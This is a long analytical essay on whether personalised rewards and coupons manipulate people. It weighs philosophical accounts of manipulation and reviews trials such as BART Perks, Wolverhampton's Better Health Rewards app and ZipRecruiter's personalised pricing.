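Wanting a discount is not a weakness. Sax avoids the word "vulnerabilities" and writes instead of exploitable characteristics, which include needs that everyone has, such as love and health. The broader term is necessary for the argument to cover health apps, but it would also mean that a bakery exploits hunger when it lets the smell of bread into the street.

Nys and Engelen draw a more useful distinction, based on the work of the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. A desire is a person's own if the person identifies with it. An unwilling addict wants the drug but wishes he didn't. An online casino that makes the urge to gamble harder to resist may be working on a similarly unwanted desire. A shop that advertises running shoes to a keen runner works on a desire she endorses. In their terms, the shop exploits her autonomy without violating it. Most coffee coupons probably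 also work on desires that people endorse.

It is hard to condemn all use of mental shortcuts to influence people, because people make most of their choices partly by habit and impulse. If Mira goes to a particular café because it is nearest the ticket gates, a coupon that sends her to another one does not replace a reasoned decision with an unreasoned one. If decisions deserved respect only when they were free of such influences, most of what people do would not qualify.

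The reply is that operators seldom know which desires their users endorse, since a compulsive shopper's data can look much like a thrifty one's. Firms can truthfully say that they never set out to weaken anybody's self-control. Nys and Engelen answer that a firm is responsible if it can foresee that its design will weaken some users' self-control, and that deliberately seeking out such users is worse. That seems right, but it narrows the charge of manipulation to some users, whom the operator may be unable to identify without collecting still more data about them.

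A related question is whether recommendations help people to be themselves. In *Recommended Selves*, Brown (2026) describes a lawyer who chose her career to please her parents and would rather be a painter. To live authentically, she has to work out which desires she endorses and then act on them.

Brown argues that current recommender systems do badly on the first count because they learn from what people do, which may not be what they would like to want. Brown reproduces a simplified formula for ranking social media posts in which a predicted share counts ten times as much as a predicted like. The formula deducts points for clickbait but ignores whether users are glad of what they clicked on. Brown is more hopeful about self-understanding. A mother who asks her brash son how he would feel about breaking bad news to patients every month may help him see that he should not be an oncologist.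 A surprising recommendation can also make people question who they are, if they can find out why the system made it.

If an app gives Mira free coffee for visiting a café, her visits become weaker evidence of which café she likes, for the app and perhaps for Mira too. And if the app suggests the café because the café paid, the suggestion isn't based on her taste, although it looks as if it is. A label reading "paid for by the café" would at least prevent that misunderstanding.

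### The operator's ends

Every business serves its own ends. Nys and Engelen quote Adam Smith's remark that we owe our dinner to the butcher's self-interest, not his benevolence, and they accept that commercial exchange can respect both sides' autonomy. Sax agrees that seeking profit from customers is not manipulation. It becomes manipulation when a firm also looks for characteristics to exploit and hides what it is doing.

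The stated aim of a health app is something its users badly want, but the operator generally earns more when people use the app more, whether the money comes from subscriptions, advertising or data. Sax argues that designers therefore optimise for engagement, and that any improvement in health is a by-product. Engagement may even harm a user's health, as when a calorie counter draws someone with a history of eating disorders back as often as possible. Sax also describes a blog that took up about 80 per cent of MyFitnessPal's home screen and presented adverts for headphones and skincare as health advice.

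The evidence about what happens inside these firms is weaker. For Headspace, it is mostly job adverts from 2018 seeking people to increase growth, retention and revenue. Sax acknowledges that such adverts suggest but do not prove how the app works, and does not try to settle whether the apps make people healthier. The case rests on the real incentives that operators face.

Nys and Engelen go further and argue that even an app which helps people pursue their own goals shows a troubling indifference if it helps only because helping pays. This test seems too demanding, since Adam Smith's butcher, who serves his customers out of self-interest, would fail it too. Users have little reason to care why an app helps them as long as it keeps helping. The motive matters because it predicts what the operator will do when help stops being profitable. Outsiders can look for signs of this, for instance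 by checking whether a walking app stops pestering people who now walk without prompting. Sax similarly suggests that firms could use their user profiles to decide whom to leave alone, and proposes something like a duty of care towards users.

The usual wording of this complaint does not fit a public scheme, because the rail agency makes no profit when Mira takes a later train. But it is still using her to benefit the passengers on the 8.10. She might not object if the agency told her this.

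### Small effects

An app that secretly targets people's weaknesses for profit may still have little effect. Susser and Grimaldi cite a prominent study in which adverts matched to people's psychological traits were nearly 50 per cent more effective than generic ones, yet fewer than 1 per cent of viewers bought anything. Other studies they review found little benefit from targeting, and in some it backfired because people thought it intrusive. These results are hard to reconcile with the common image in this debate of people as puppets.

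One reply is that even a small percentage of a large audience is many people. The adverts in that study reached more than 3.5 million people, 1 per cent of whom is more than 35,000. Sax argues similarly that an app that has tens of millions of users and is designed to manipulate them will almost certainly succeed with some.

Susser and Grimaldi reply that many ethical concerns do not depend on whether the influence works. An operator that gathers intimate data to time its coupons has intruded on people's privacy even if nobody redeems one. This is a good point about privacy, but it doesn't support the claim about autonomy. Under the hidden-influence account, people have been manipulated only if the influence succeeds, so a voucher that Mira ignores has not undermined her autonomy. Klenk's definition also covers failed attempts, so it is better suited to judging operators than to counting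 victims.

Average effects cannot show whether a reward is manipulative. If purchases rise by one percentage point, the reward may have swayed many people very slightly or a few people a great deal, and those few would have the stronger complaint.

So the argument shows that particular offers undermine autonomy, not that reward apps do so as a class. It applies most strongly to offers that persuade through something hidden from the user and appeal to a desire the user would rather not have.

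### Four offers compared

The table applies the accounts to four offers. Most verdicts are inferences from the definitions, because few of these writers discuss rewards at length.

| Offer | Hidden influence | Indifference to reasons | Too little reflection | Hypernudge | Ethics of incentives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open off-peak discount | Not manipulative | Depends on why the operator chose it | Not manipulative | No | Acceptable |
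| Voucher timed to a low mood | Manipulative if intended | Manipulative | Highly manipulative | Yes | Doubtful purpose, weakened choice |
| Streak that expires at midnight | Borderline | Usually manipulative | Somewhat manipulative | Only if the app adapts it to each user | Possible harm to character |
| Health reward the user chose in advance | Not manipulative | Not manipulative if it reminds users of their own reasons | Consent justifies it | Possibly | Acceptable if the user can leave |

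An open discount is the easy case because everybody can see the rule and the reason for it, and people can compare the saving with the inconvenience. Only the indifference account raises a problem. Under that account, an agency that chooses a discount is still manipulative if it would have used guilt had guilt been better at reducing crowding on trains. That may be worth knowing about the agency, but it seems a poor reason to object to the discount.

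The voucher timed to a low mood is objectionable on all the moral accounts. It closely resembles the psychiatrist's advert, and the technology for it may have existed for years. Susser and colleagues recount that in 2017 an Australian newspaper reported on internal Facebook documents about detecting when teenagers felt insecure or worthless. Facebook said it had never used this information to target adverts.

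A reward app's algorithm could do something similar without being told to, by learning that people who scroll at two in the morning redeem more vouchers. On the hidden-influence account, manipulation must be intentional, so the operator could plead ignorance until someone showed them the pattern. Klenk's later version avoids this problem because it depends on what the system selects for, not on what anyone intended. A charity that sent free swimming passes to people in low spirits would have a better motive than a shop, but it would still be acting on an uninvited guess about their state of mind.

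A streak counts the consecutive days on which a user has done something, and it resets to zero after a missed day. A man with a 60-day walking streak might get a message at 11.40 p.m. saying that he is 600 steps short. Nothing about the message is secret, but Susser and colleagues list countdown clocks among the techniques that rush people into acting without deliberation. They also describe how Uber reminded drivers who tried to log off that they were close to an earnings goal. However, they acknowledge that many people understand such tactics perfectly well, so the streak is a borderline case for them.

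People dislike losing something more than they enjoy gaining it. A government campaign might exploit this by telling households how much they lose by wasting energy, but Sunstein thinks this is probably not manipulative, because they can still weigh up the facts. He is more critical of banks that urged customers not to "lose" an overdraft service that was expensive for them. The streak differs from both because the app invented the loss. Wasted energy costs money whether or not anybody mentions it, but the man keeps the benefit of his 60 days of walking even if the streak ends at midnight. Some users enjoy the game, and Sunstein notes that being manipulated can be fun within limits. A streak is more worrying when people keep going only to protect the number, and even more so when it counts purchases.

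The last offer is a commitment device, an arrangement people make in advance to help themselves resist a later temptation. A user might ask her app to release a voucher each week only if she has walked on five days. Nys and Engelen cite fitness apps as an example of commercial design that can promote autonomy by helping people overcome procrastination and weak will. The voucher encourages her to do something she has already decided she wants to do, so it also brings her actions closer to the desires she endorses, as authenticity in Brown's sense requires.

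Her consent covers only the arrangement she agreed to. If the app later starts promoting snacks at the times of day when she is most likely to give in, her agreement in January does not excuse it. Letting her cancel after a delay of a few days would be a reasonable compromise, since the arrangement is useless if she can cancel at the moment of temptation, and the app has too much power over her if she can never cancel.

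### Whether a public purpose excuses the method

Suppose the rail agency finds that messages timed for when commuters are most flustered persuade more of them to avoid the crowded 8.10 train than an open discount does. Many people would object if a shop used the same tactic to sell coffee. The agency might say that its purpose makes the tactic acceptable.

A paternalist judges steering by whether it benefits the person being steered. Sunstein suggests that, in terms of welfare, the rule against manipulation is a rule of thumb. It usually works because people know their own interests best, but it can fail when the manipulator is well informed and sincerely concerned for them. A public walking app might sometimes meet that standard, if it had good evidence that its users were healthier and glad of it. The rail agency can't use this defence, because Mira's wait is meant to benefit other passengers.

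A liberal objects to manipulation even when the result is good. Susser and colleagues argue that purely benevolent manipulation still harms people because it damages how they make decisions. They compare it to losing a lifelong bad habit overnight, which would please a person but also leave them confused and suspicious about the cause. They accept that a large enough benefit can outweigh the harm, for example when only manipulation will save someone's life, but they expect such cases to be rare. Sunstein (2025), in *The Right Not To Be Manipulated*, now argues for a moral right against manipulation. In law, he would start by banning the worst practices, because a general legal right might be too vague.

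Liberals can support measures against crowding on trains, because Mira's choice of train affects other people. The agency can fairly charge more at peak times, or pay passengers to travel later and tell them why. Because it has these open methods, it would need to show that they had failed before it could defend a hidden one, even if the hidden one was cheaper.

One democratic test is who authorised the scheme. A council that has debated and approved an app has an authority that a café lacks, and passengers can campaign to change the formula if the council publishes it. But voters can authorise only what they understand, and *Manipulation in Politics* notes that manipulation appears to undermine the consent on which democratic legitimacy depends. Sunstein concludes that an individual's consent justifies manipulation, but transparency and democratic authorisation do not.

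The democratic argument for letting a majority tax people who voted against it also supports open incentives, because people can see and oppose them much as they can a tax. But it doesn't justify timing messages to passengers' moods if passengers have no idea that the agency is reading their moods.

A public purpose can justify asking Mira to wait forty minutes to benefit strangers, which would be an odd request from a café. It may also be enough to justify a mild device such as a vivid slogan. But a public purpose doesn't make it fair to catch her when she is flustered, and the agency has less excuse for doing so than the café because it can change the fares instead.

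## Randomised trials of reward schemes run for a public purpose

Few public agencies have tested offers like Mira's against a control group, but Bay Area Rapid Transit (BART) has. Passenger numbers on its trains between San Francisco and Oakland rose by about 75 per cent between 2004 and 2016. BART then tried a scheme called BART Perks, which paid volunteers to travel at less crowded times. Phase I, closely modelled on an earlier scheme in Singapore, ran for six months from August 2016. Phase II, the only phase with a control group, ran from December 2018 to June 2019.

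### Moving rail passengers in San Francisco

For Phase II, BART handed out flyers at three busy downtown stations on one December morning and emailed some Phase I participants. About 1,900 people joined. Each invitation carried a code that randomly assigned its holder to one of two groups (BART, 2019). From the start, the first group could receive offers to change their commute, while the second had to wait three months. Before the scheme began, the two groups travelled at nearly the same times.

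The software worked out when each regular commuter usually entered the station and predicted how crowded the trains would be. It then looked for a 20-minute window, up to 40 minutes earlier or later, when the commuter could travel instead to reduce overall crowding. If it found one, it offered points worth about $1 for every trip started in that window. It also limited how many people received offers for each window, so that the rewarded trains would not fill up even if they all switched. Participants exchanged their points for gift cards, mostly from Amazon.

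Over roughly the first three months, people with offers made a larger share of their trips in the rewarded windows than people without offers. The table shows the increase for each type of offer.

| Offer | All participants | New recruits | People from Phase I |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morning, travel earlier | 6% | 5% | 19% |
| Morning, travel later | 19% | 6% | 31% |
| Evening, travel earlier | 13% | 15% | 21% |
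| Evening, travel later | 20% | 16% | 27% |

People from Phase I made up about a third of the total. They had asked to hear about future schemes, so they were probably unusually keen on rewards. The new recruits are therefore a better guide to how other passengers would respond. All these figures are best read as approximate. For instance, the 13 per cent for earlier evening trips is lower than the figure for either of the groups it combines.

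The percentages appear to be relative, so someone who went from ten trips in the window to twelve would count as a 20 per cent increase. The absolute changes were small. Hahn, Metcalfe and Tam (2024), in *Welfare Estimates of Shifting Peak Travel*, analysed the same trial and found that an offer to travel earlier raised the chance of travelling in the rewarded window on a given day by 3.4 percentage points, and an offer to travel later raised it by 2.2 points. BART also tested some rewards for leisure trips. One, for taking the train to a baseball game, increased such trips by 169 per cent, but only four people went.

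Money could not remove some obstacles to changing when people commuted. In a survey of participants, 34 per cent said they could rarely or never move their commute by 20 to 40 minutes. Asked what stopped them from travelling later, 40 per cent said their employer would not allow it.

### What a shifted trip cost

Nearly 18,000 people joined Phase I, but an average of only 250 moved out of the morning peak, according to Railway PRO's *San Francisco*, a trade-press report on the preliminary results. Passengers earned five points a mile in the hours just before and after the peak and one point a mile during it. BART was therefore paying people who had always travelled at 7 o'clock, and even people who stayed on the crowded trains. Most took their rewards through a game of chance that could pay nothing or as much as $100. BART calculates that it spent $10 in rewards for each trip moved out of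 the peak in the tunnel corridor, or $7 across the whole network.

It gives a figure of about $1 for Phase II, and attributes the fall mainly to rewarding only changes from a person's usual behaviour and partly to the wider choice of times. The first reason is also why the café's regular customer was a poor use of a coupon.

The $1 figure looks too low, though. The average offer was also about $1, so a shifted trip could cost that little only if every rewarded trip was a shifted one. But people in the control group made some trips in those windows without a reward. If they made 100 such trips and a group of the same size with offers made 120, the top of BART's range, BART would have paid for 120 trips to gain 20, or $6 for each extra trip. At the bottom of the range, where 100 trips become 106, the cost is nearly $18. This calculation assumes that BART's percentages are relative, as its wording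 suggests. The new design very probably wasted less money than the old one, but a tenfold saving is doubtful.

The $1 also excludes the cost of staff, software and other rewards. BART offered a $5 sign-up bonus to a random half of the people it invited. These bonuses made up a fifth of the value of all rewards, but they did not make people more likely to join. 19 per cent of participants earned less than the $5 minimum for a gift card, so they got nothing.

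The rewards also went mostly to people who were fairly well off. Only 4 per cent of participants had a household income below $50,000, compared with 26 per cent of all BART passengers and 14 per cent of those commuting to downtown San Francisco, partly because BART recruited where its trains were fullest, in a district of well-paid office jobs. Any scheme that pays people to avoid the rush hour will tend to favour better-off commuters, and BART acknowledges that a larger version would have to deal with this problem.

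BART also worries that people joined because they liked incentives and could easily change their hours. Hahn and colleagues think this matters less than it might seem, because the flyers advertised money for surveys and for evening and weekend travel but did not mention commuting at other times, so new recruits could not have joined to be paid for changing their commute. The recruits also did not know they were in an experiment. This makes their response a better guide to how other passengers would behave, but it is an awkward way for a public agency to introduce a scheme that depends on trust.

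### Whether the shift was worth paying for

Moving a passenger is only useful if the benefits exceed the costs, including the inconvenience to the passenger. Hahn and colleagues estimated this for Phase I, using records from about 17,500 participants. Without a random control group, they compared participants with the rest of the network, and early joiners with people who joined later. The share of participants' morning trips that fell in the peak hour dropped by 2.1 percentage points. Their formula for the benefit per person is

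(p − C₁)·Δ₁ + (p − s/2 − C₂)·Δ₂

Here p is the average fare of $3.99 and s is the average reward of $0.25. C₁ is the cost to everybody of one more trip in the peak, and C₂ is the cost of one more trip outside it, counting the running of the trains and the crowding and delay for others. Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the changes in the number of trips. The formula includes s/2 because the trip is worth, on average, slightly less than the full fare to passengers who travel only for the reward.

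Hahn and colleagues put C₁ at $3.22 and C₂ at $1.89, so each peak trip that disappears is a loss of 77 cents and each new off-peak trip is a gain of about $1.98. Overall, the scheme produced a net benefit of 36 cents for every dollar of rewards.

On these figures, all of the benefit comes from additional off-peak trips. Relieving the peak, which was the purpose of the scheme, counts as a small loss because the average peak passenger pays more than the trip costs, even after allowing for crowding. Removing a peak trip produces a gain only in the tunnel corridor, where the trip costs $4.12, and that gain is tiny.

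The result therefore depends on whether Perks attracted new trips, and the evidence for that is mixed. Users' total morning trips rose after they joined, but a comparison of early joiners with people who had yet to join showed no clear increase. Using the estimates from that comparison in the formula reduces the benefit by roughly two-fifths.

Phase II targeted its offers much more precisely, but some still lowered total welfare. Hahn and colleagues explain that the algorithm considered only crowding and had no information about how willing passengers were to move. Gains from spreading out the peak may also vary by place. Kreindler (2024) tested peak-hour road charges in a field experiment in Bangalore and concluded from simulations that even the best charges would benefit commuters only slightly, mainly because of how delays there grow with traffic.

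### Paying for steps and vegetables in Wolverhampton

England's Department of Health and Social Care (DHSC) funded a much larger trial in 2023, of an app called Better Health: Rewards. The firm HeadUp built the app, and the Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy, evaluated it. According to DHSC's summary of the results, *Better Health* (2025), 34,900 adults in Wolverhampton agreed to take part. Of these, 12,767 completed a baseline period of wearing a fitness tracker and recording their meals, and were then randomly assigned to groups. Five months later, 7,387 were still opening the app at least once a month.

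Everyone got the app, a free tracker if they needed one, and points for completing up to two challenges a week, such as walking more or choosing healthier desserts. The groups differed only in what the points were worth, which was nothing in the control group and up to £26, £131 or £183 over 20 weeks in the other three. Everyone could also earn up to £70 for supplying data, which was more than the £26 group could earn from the challenges.

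*Evaluation of a financial incentives scheme to support healthy eating* (Tagliaferri, Brown and colleagues, 2024) found that people offered money ate 21 grams more fruit and vegetables a day than the control group, about a quarter of a portion. This raised their intake from 166 to 187 grams, still below the recommended minimum of 400. They also ate slightly more fibre, but their sugar intake, saturated fat intake and body weight did not clearly change.

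The diet figures rely on people remembering what they had eaten the day before. The average participant reported about 1,200 kilocalories a day, which is implausibly low, so many must have left things out. If people with money at stake were more likely to remember the vegetables they had eaten, the true effect would be smaller than 21 grams.

### The dispute over tracker wear time

The result for physical activity depends on which days' data are included. The evaluators had planned, in a pre-registered protocol, to use a day's data only if the participant had worn the tracker for at least six hours. They later learned that this rule discarded a lot of good data. About 11 per cent of participants wore the tracker for less than six hours on an average day, and some step counts came from phones, for which wear time is irrelevant. The evaluators therefore repeated the analysis without the rule.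 DHSC's *Annex A* (2025) then extended this second analysis to earlier months, separate reward levels and subgroups.

| Effect of offering money | Days with at least six hours' wear | All days |
|---|---|---|
| Steps a day at month 5 | +42 (−170 to 254) | +256 (71 to 442) |
| Active minutes a day at month 5 | +1.1 (−0.05 to 2.3) | +1.9 (1.0 to 2.9) |
| Steps a day at months 1, 3 and 5 | +151, +88, +42 | +149, +185, +256 |

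The brackets give 95 per cent confidence intervals, the ranges of effects reasonably compatible with the data. At month 5, there is a small effect under the wider rule but no clear effect under the original one. Whether the effect on steps fades or grows also depends on which rule is used.

There is a good case for the wider analysis because it includes about 40 per cent more people, among them more men, younger adults and residents of poorer areas. DHSC also says the evaluators agreed the change before they could see the month 5 data.

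But Tagliaferri and colleagues suggest that some of the additional participants may have put their trackers on mainly when they expected to earn something, such as before a long walk. If money led people to record more of the walking they already did, the step count would rise without anyone getting fitter. The evaluators saw no clear differences in wear time between groups, which counts against this explanation but doesn't rule it out, because people could wear the tracker for the same number of hours and choose those hours more carefully.

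The pattern across reward levels is a stronger reason for caution. In the wider analysis, the medium reward increased daily steps by 736 and the low reward by 106, while the high reward reduced them by 4. It is hard to see why a medium reward of £131 would get people walking more and a high reward of £183 would not. Tagliaferri and colleagues found a similar pattern under the original rule and thought it could be due to chance. The results for active minutes are more consistent, with each reward level adding about two a day. The rewards probably produced a little more brisk activity, but their effect on steps remains uncertain.

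Missing data weaken both versions. Under the six-hour rule, only 28 per cent of the control group and 39 per cent of the best-paid group had usable data on active minutes at month 5. The evaluators gave extra weight to participants who resembled those who had left, but this corrects only for differences they had recorded.

DHSC puts the larger figures first, in a table headed as the primary outcome. It then says that the analysis set out in the protocol found no effect, without giving the numbers. DHSC also reports gains for women and for people in poorer areas from its own subgroup analysis, but it did not adjust for the number of comparisons, so some of these gains could be due to chance.

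There was a sound reason for the change, and both analyses are public, so the department did not hide the unfavourable result. But it paid for the scheme and may want to expand it, so it has an interest in what the trial finds. The registered protocol, last updated in August 2023, kept the six-hour rule. If the evaluators had amended it as soon as they found the problem, nobody would have to take the department's word for the timing. The result under the protocol should therefore be treated as the main finding, and the result under the wider measure as a good reason to run another trial with a better measure of activity.

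One finding suggests that such schemes can reach people who need them. Half of the participants lived in deprived areas, and Tagliaferri and colleagues found that money was more likely to keep them in the scheme. Under the original rule, the gain in active minutes was clearest among people who had been inactive, at 2.1 minutes a day. The gain in fruit and vegetables was larger in better-off areas, perhaps because people have to pay for fruit and vegetables but can walk for free.

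### Cash, charity and prizes

Cash had a larger effect in a much shorter trial in Japan. Sasaki, Ishihara and Kurokawa (2025), in *Scaling Charitable Incentives*, recruited 808 smartphone users around Tokyo and Osaka and recorded their steps for one week in February 2024. They randomly assigned people to no reward, cash, a donation to charity linked to their steps, or a choice between cash and charity. Cash added about 1,000 steps a day. The charity reward had no detectable effect, and the estimate was precise enough to make a large effect unlikely.

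Differences in trial design could explain why money had more effect in Japan than in Wolverhampton, even if walkers in both places are equally responsive to it. Many people can walk an extra ten minutes a day for a week, but keeping it up for five months is harder. The Wolverhampton control group also received a new tracker, weekly challenges and payments for data, all of which may have encouraged them to walk more. The trial therefore measured only the additional effect of the financial reward.

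The Japanese researchers also asked 1,200 local government officials and 1,200 private-sector employees to predict the results. Both groups greatly overestimated how much charity rewards would increase walking and participation. A quarter of the local governments in the survey had run sports events that used such rewards.

The officials chose as they did partly because their predictions were mistaken and partly because they cared about their organisation's reputation. People did tend to think better of an organisation that offered charity rewards than of one that offered cash, so a public body can have a reason to choose the reward that does less to increase walking.

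Prizes had no measurable effect on how people travelled in the Swiss contest that used a tracking app. *How (Not) to Incentivize Sustainable Mobility* reports that the organisers, at a university in Lucerne, offered 3,150 Swiss francs in prizes in spring 2024. The researchers could analyse data from 195 of the 264 students and staff who joined. They randomly assigned participants to nine combinations of three prize conditions and three message conditions, with a control in each set. Neither the prizes nor the messages about what other people did or ought to do raised participants' scores.

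The trial had about 65 people in each prize condition, so it could easily have missed a modest effect. The prizes were also small, at roughly 16 francs for each person analysed. Other schemes in the paper's review did better with simpler rewards. In Czech cities, a small payment for each kilometre cycled to work or school increased cycling. A similar payment worked in Norway, where a lottery version did slightly less well.

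The scoring system was also flawed because it counted trips and ignored distance. A trip on foot or by bicycle earned two points, a trip by public transport one, and a trip by car or plane none, so a person who took a flight and two short walks would outscore someone who stayed at home. The organisers avoided negative points partly because participants could have switched off the tracking before getting into a car. Even if the prizes had raised the scores, this would not have shown that anyone's travel had become cleaner.

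### After the rewards stop

A scheme is much better value if people keep their new habits once the rewards end. Critics fear that payment displaces people's own reasons for doing something, so that when the payment stops they do less of it than before they were paid. Psychologists call this crowding out. In a 1971 experiment, the psychologist Edward Deci paid students to solve puzzles and found that they spent less of their free time on them once the payment ended.

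Some findings fit this worry. In Wolverhampton, people who were already active when the trial began did 0.7 fewer active minutes a day if they were offered money, while inactive people did more. Crowding out would predict this, because active people have the most enjoyment to lose. But chance could easily have produced the fall, and the app did not encourage anyone to go beyond 8,000 steps a day, so active people had little to aim for. Sasaki and colleagues also cite research in which charity rewards may have put people off a voluntary activity altogether, which suggests that rewards don't always add to people's existing motives.

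The evidence on what people do after rewards end is more reassuring. Tagliaferri and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 23 studies in which financial incentives raised walking by 607 steps a day while they were offered. Three to six months after they ended, the difference was still 514 steps. If rewards usually crowded out motivation, people who had received them would by then have been walking less than those who had not. Some people could still have lost interest without it showing in the average, and those who stay in a study after the money stops may be the most committed.

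Changes in travel habits can also partly persist after the rewards end. During Phase I of BART Perks, participants' share of trips in the peak hour was 2.1 percentage points lower, and over the six months after the phase ended it was still 0.9 points lower. Hahn and colleagues suggest that people had rearranged their days and found it a nuisance to change back, or had discovered that they preferred the new time. *How (Not) to Incentivize Sustainable Mobility* cites a large Swedish study in which free trial periods on public transport also had lasting effects.

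Crowding out, where a reward weakens people's own motivation, is probably a smaller danger for train travel than for exercise, because hardly anyone takes a rush-hour train for pleasure. A commuter who has agreed new hours with an employer can also keep to them without further effort, whereas a walker has to make the effort every day.

The two largest recent experiments did not settle whether rewards do lasting damage to motivation. The Wolverhampton trial did not follow people after the rewards ended, and because of an error the app never prompted participants to complete its motivation survey at month 5. In Phase II of BART Perks, the control group began receiving offers in April, which left nobody to compare the others with. The available evidence suggests that lasting damage is unusual, but there is little evidence about people who already enjoyed what the app began paying them to do.

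### From volunteers to a whole city

All these trials tested people who chose to join, and often only a small share did. About one in sixteen adults in Wolverhampton reached randomisation. In Lucerne, 264 of more than 10,000 students and staff took part. Random assignment makes the comparison between groups fair, but it doesn't make participants representative of the people who didn't join.

This matters because a scheme has to be large to relieve crowding. BART estimates from a simulation that cutting its measure of crowding by 5 per cent would take 30,000 to 75,000 users and cost about $1.9 million a year. Buying enough train cars to provide the same space would cost about $6 million a year. But the estimate assumes that tens of thousands of newcomers would respond like the first 1,900. Hahn and colleagues calculated that if passengers outside Phase I were half as responsive as those in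 it, the net benefit per dollar of rewards would fall from 36 cents to about 20.

A larger scheme would also draw some passengers back to the peak by making it less crowded. Hahn and colleagues estimate that this would make the reduction in peak travel about 15 per cent smaller. A trial with 1,900 people can show that an offer led volunteers to take different trains, but it is too small to detect this effect, or any change in crowding, on a network that carries more than 400,000 passengers each weekday.

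Neither of the two big trials tested whether personalised steering works better than a plain discount. In San Francisco, the control group received no commuting offers, and in Wolverhampton it had the same app and personalised challenges as everyone else. Phase II of BART Perks looked more efficient than Phase I, but the two phases differed in their participants, rewards and rules as well as their targeting. An agency that wants to justify collecting people's travel histories would need to randomly assign some passengers to personalised offers and others to a uniform off-peak discount.

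## Experiments on commercial coupons and recommendations

Public agencies have rarely compared personalised offers with untargeted ones. Firms have done so more often, because targeting costs money and they need to earn it back. Their experiments mostly measure purchases, revenue or time spent in an app, and seldom record whether customers were happy with the result.

### Coupons aimed by place and movement

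*Mobile Targeting Using Customer Trajectory Patterns*, by Ghose, Li and Liu, describes an unusually detailed test in a large shopping mall over 14 days in June 2014. The researchers tracked shoppers who used the mall's free Wi-Fi to within about two metres. Shoppers had to give their age, income range and type of credit card to log on. The software recorded which shops people visited, how long they stayed and how fast they walked, and grouped people who moved in similar ways. It then offered each person a coupon for a shop they had not yet tried but others in their group often visited.

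The experiment produced 83,370 responses, divided almost equally among four groups. The table gives averages after the researchers adjusted the samples so that each group received a similar mix of shops' coupons.

| Coupon | Redeemed | Total spending in the mall | Time in the mall | Satisfaction rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | $85 | 47 minutes | 2.6 |
| For a random shop | 14% | $82 | 53 minutes | 2.3 |
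| Based on current location | 21% | $170 | 66 minutes | 3.4 |
| Based on movements | 31% | $193 | 72 minutes | 4.3 |

The ranking of the groups is believable, but the size of the effect is not. Shoppers with movement-based coupons spent on average $108 more than shoppers without coupons, although fewer than a third redeemed one. If all the extra spending came from those who redeemed a coupon, they spent about $350 more each, which is four times what the average shopper without a coupon spent. The spending figures come from forms that shoppers filled in at the till and a survey as they left. The researchers dropped people whose answers at the till did not match the details they had given when logging on. Only buyers filled in the till form, so a coupon that prompted a purchase could also have affected who stayed in the data.

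The experiment measured shoppers' satisfaction, which most commercial experiments don't, and the ratings favour targeting. Well-chosen coupons pleased shoppers, while irrelevant ones seem to have annoyed them slightly. But shoppers gave these ratings as they left, before they had used what they bought or seen the credit card bill. The experiment also had no group that received the same plain discount at every shop, so it is unclear whether pleasing shoppers required tracking them.

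The movement-based coupons were less effective at raising the mall's revenue from people browsing many kinds of shop. Ghose and colleagues suggest that precise offers can reduce impulse buying in this group, contrary to a common worry about targeting. Shoppers might well see this as a benefit, although the mall would see it as a drawback.

*Mobile Push vs. Pull Targeting and Geo-Conquesting* reports a randomised experiment in which a retailer aimed coupons at people near its competitors' stores. Sending the coupon to people's phones raised redemption by 6.0 per cent compared with leaving them to look for it in the app. This is useful to the retailer, but much of the gain may be sales taken from its competitors.

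Passengers on crowded trains like Mira's were more likely to buy something after receiving an offer on their phone. Andrews, Luo and colleagues (2016), in *Mobile Ad Effectiveness*, studied 14,972 phone users on underground trains. A phone company sent offers to randomly chosen passengers and estimated crowding from the number of active phones on the train. When there were fewer than two people per square metre, 2.1 per cent of recipients bought something, compared with 4.3 per cent when there were five. The offers were for digital services such as video streaming, according to *In a maddening subway crowd?* (2016), a press release from INFORMS, the professional body that published the research.

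The phone company randomised the offers but not the crowding, so people on packed trains may differ in other ways from people on empty ones. The researchers allowed for time of day, day of the week and phone habits. They also found the same pattern when unexpected delays filled the trains. This makes it fairly credible that crowding itself matters, although a delay also gives passengers more time to look at their phones.

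Andrews and colleagues think that passengers on crowded trains withdraw into their phones. They describe these passengers as "more susceptible" to adverts and also call the adverts a possible "welcome relief". The purchase rate fits either description. Knowing how many buyers were still using the streaming service a month later would help decide between them. For an app with mixed aims, the finding implies a conflict of interest. An operator that earns a fee for each accepted offer could expect about twice as much per message on a packed train, while the rail agency wants to get rid of packed trains.

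Newer tests of machine-learned coupons, such as those at the home-decor retailer and iFood, produced much smaller gains than the mall experiment. Both firms already targeted customers and compared a new method with their old one, whereas the mall compared targeted coupons with random coupons or none. The newer results are therefore the better guide to how much a more sophisticated algorithm adds for a firm that already personalises.

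### Who gains from a personal price

Personalised coupons amount to personal prices, and the best experiment on who gains from such prices involved employers rather than shoppers. For *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare*, Dubé and Misra (2022) worked with ZipRecruiter, a website that charges employers a monthly fee to find job applicants. They studied its smaller customers, typically firms with fewer than 50 employees.

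In the first experiment, in 2015, 7,867 prospective customers each saw one of ten randomly chosen prices between $19 and $399 a month. The usual price was $99, and doubling it reduced sign-ups by only a quarter. Dubé and Misra then estimated how each type of customer responds to price, using details that customers had entered themselves, such as their state, the kind of job and the benefits on offer. In their model, the chance that a customer buys at price p is

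e^(a − bp) / (1 + e^(a − bp))

Here a is how attractive the service is to that type of customer, and b is how strongly the price puts them off. The same two numbers give the customer's expected surplus, which is the difference between the most they would pay and what they do pay, counted as zero if they don't buy:

ln(1 + e^(a − bp)) / b

According to the model, the most profitable single price was $327. The most profitable personal prices ranged from $126 to $6,292, with a median of $277.

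A second experiment tested these recommendations on about 5,300 new prospective customers. ZipRecruiter charged some of them $99, some $249, and some a personal price of no more than $499. It earned an average of $22.57 per prospective customer at $99, $37.79 at $249 and $41.59 with personal prices. So most of the increase came from finding out that it could charge everybody more. Personal prices earned about 10 per cent more than the flat $249 price, a difference that falls just short of the usual standard of statistical significance.

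Whether customers gain from personal prices depends on the price they would otherwise have paid.

| Personal prices compared with | Change in customers' total surplus | Customers who pay less |
|---|---|---|
| $99, the old price | Falls for everyone | None |
| $249, the price ZipRecruiter adopted | −11% with the $499 cap | Fewer than half |
| $327, the most profitable single price | −2% with the cap, −25% without it | 63% |

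The entry "fewer than half" follows from the median personal price of $277; the other entries come from Dubé and Misra. They use $327 as their main comparison because a firm that had studied its market would eventually charge about that much. That is a reasonable choice for an economist, but a customer used to paying $99 would be unlikely to see $277 as a discount.

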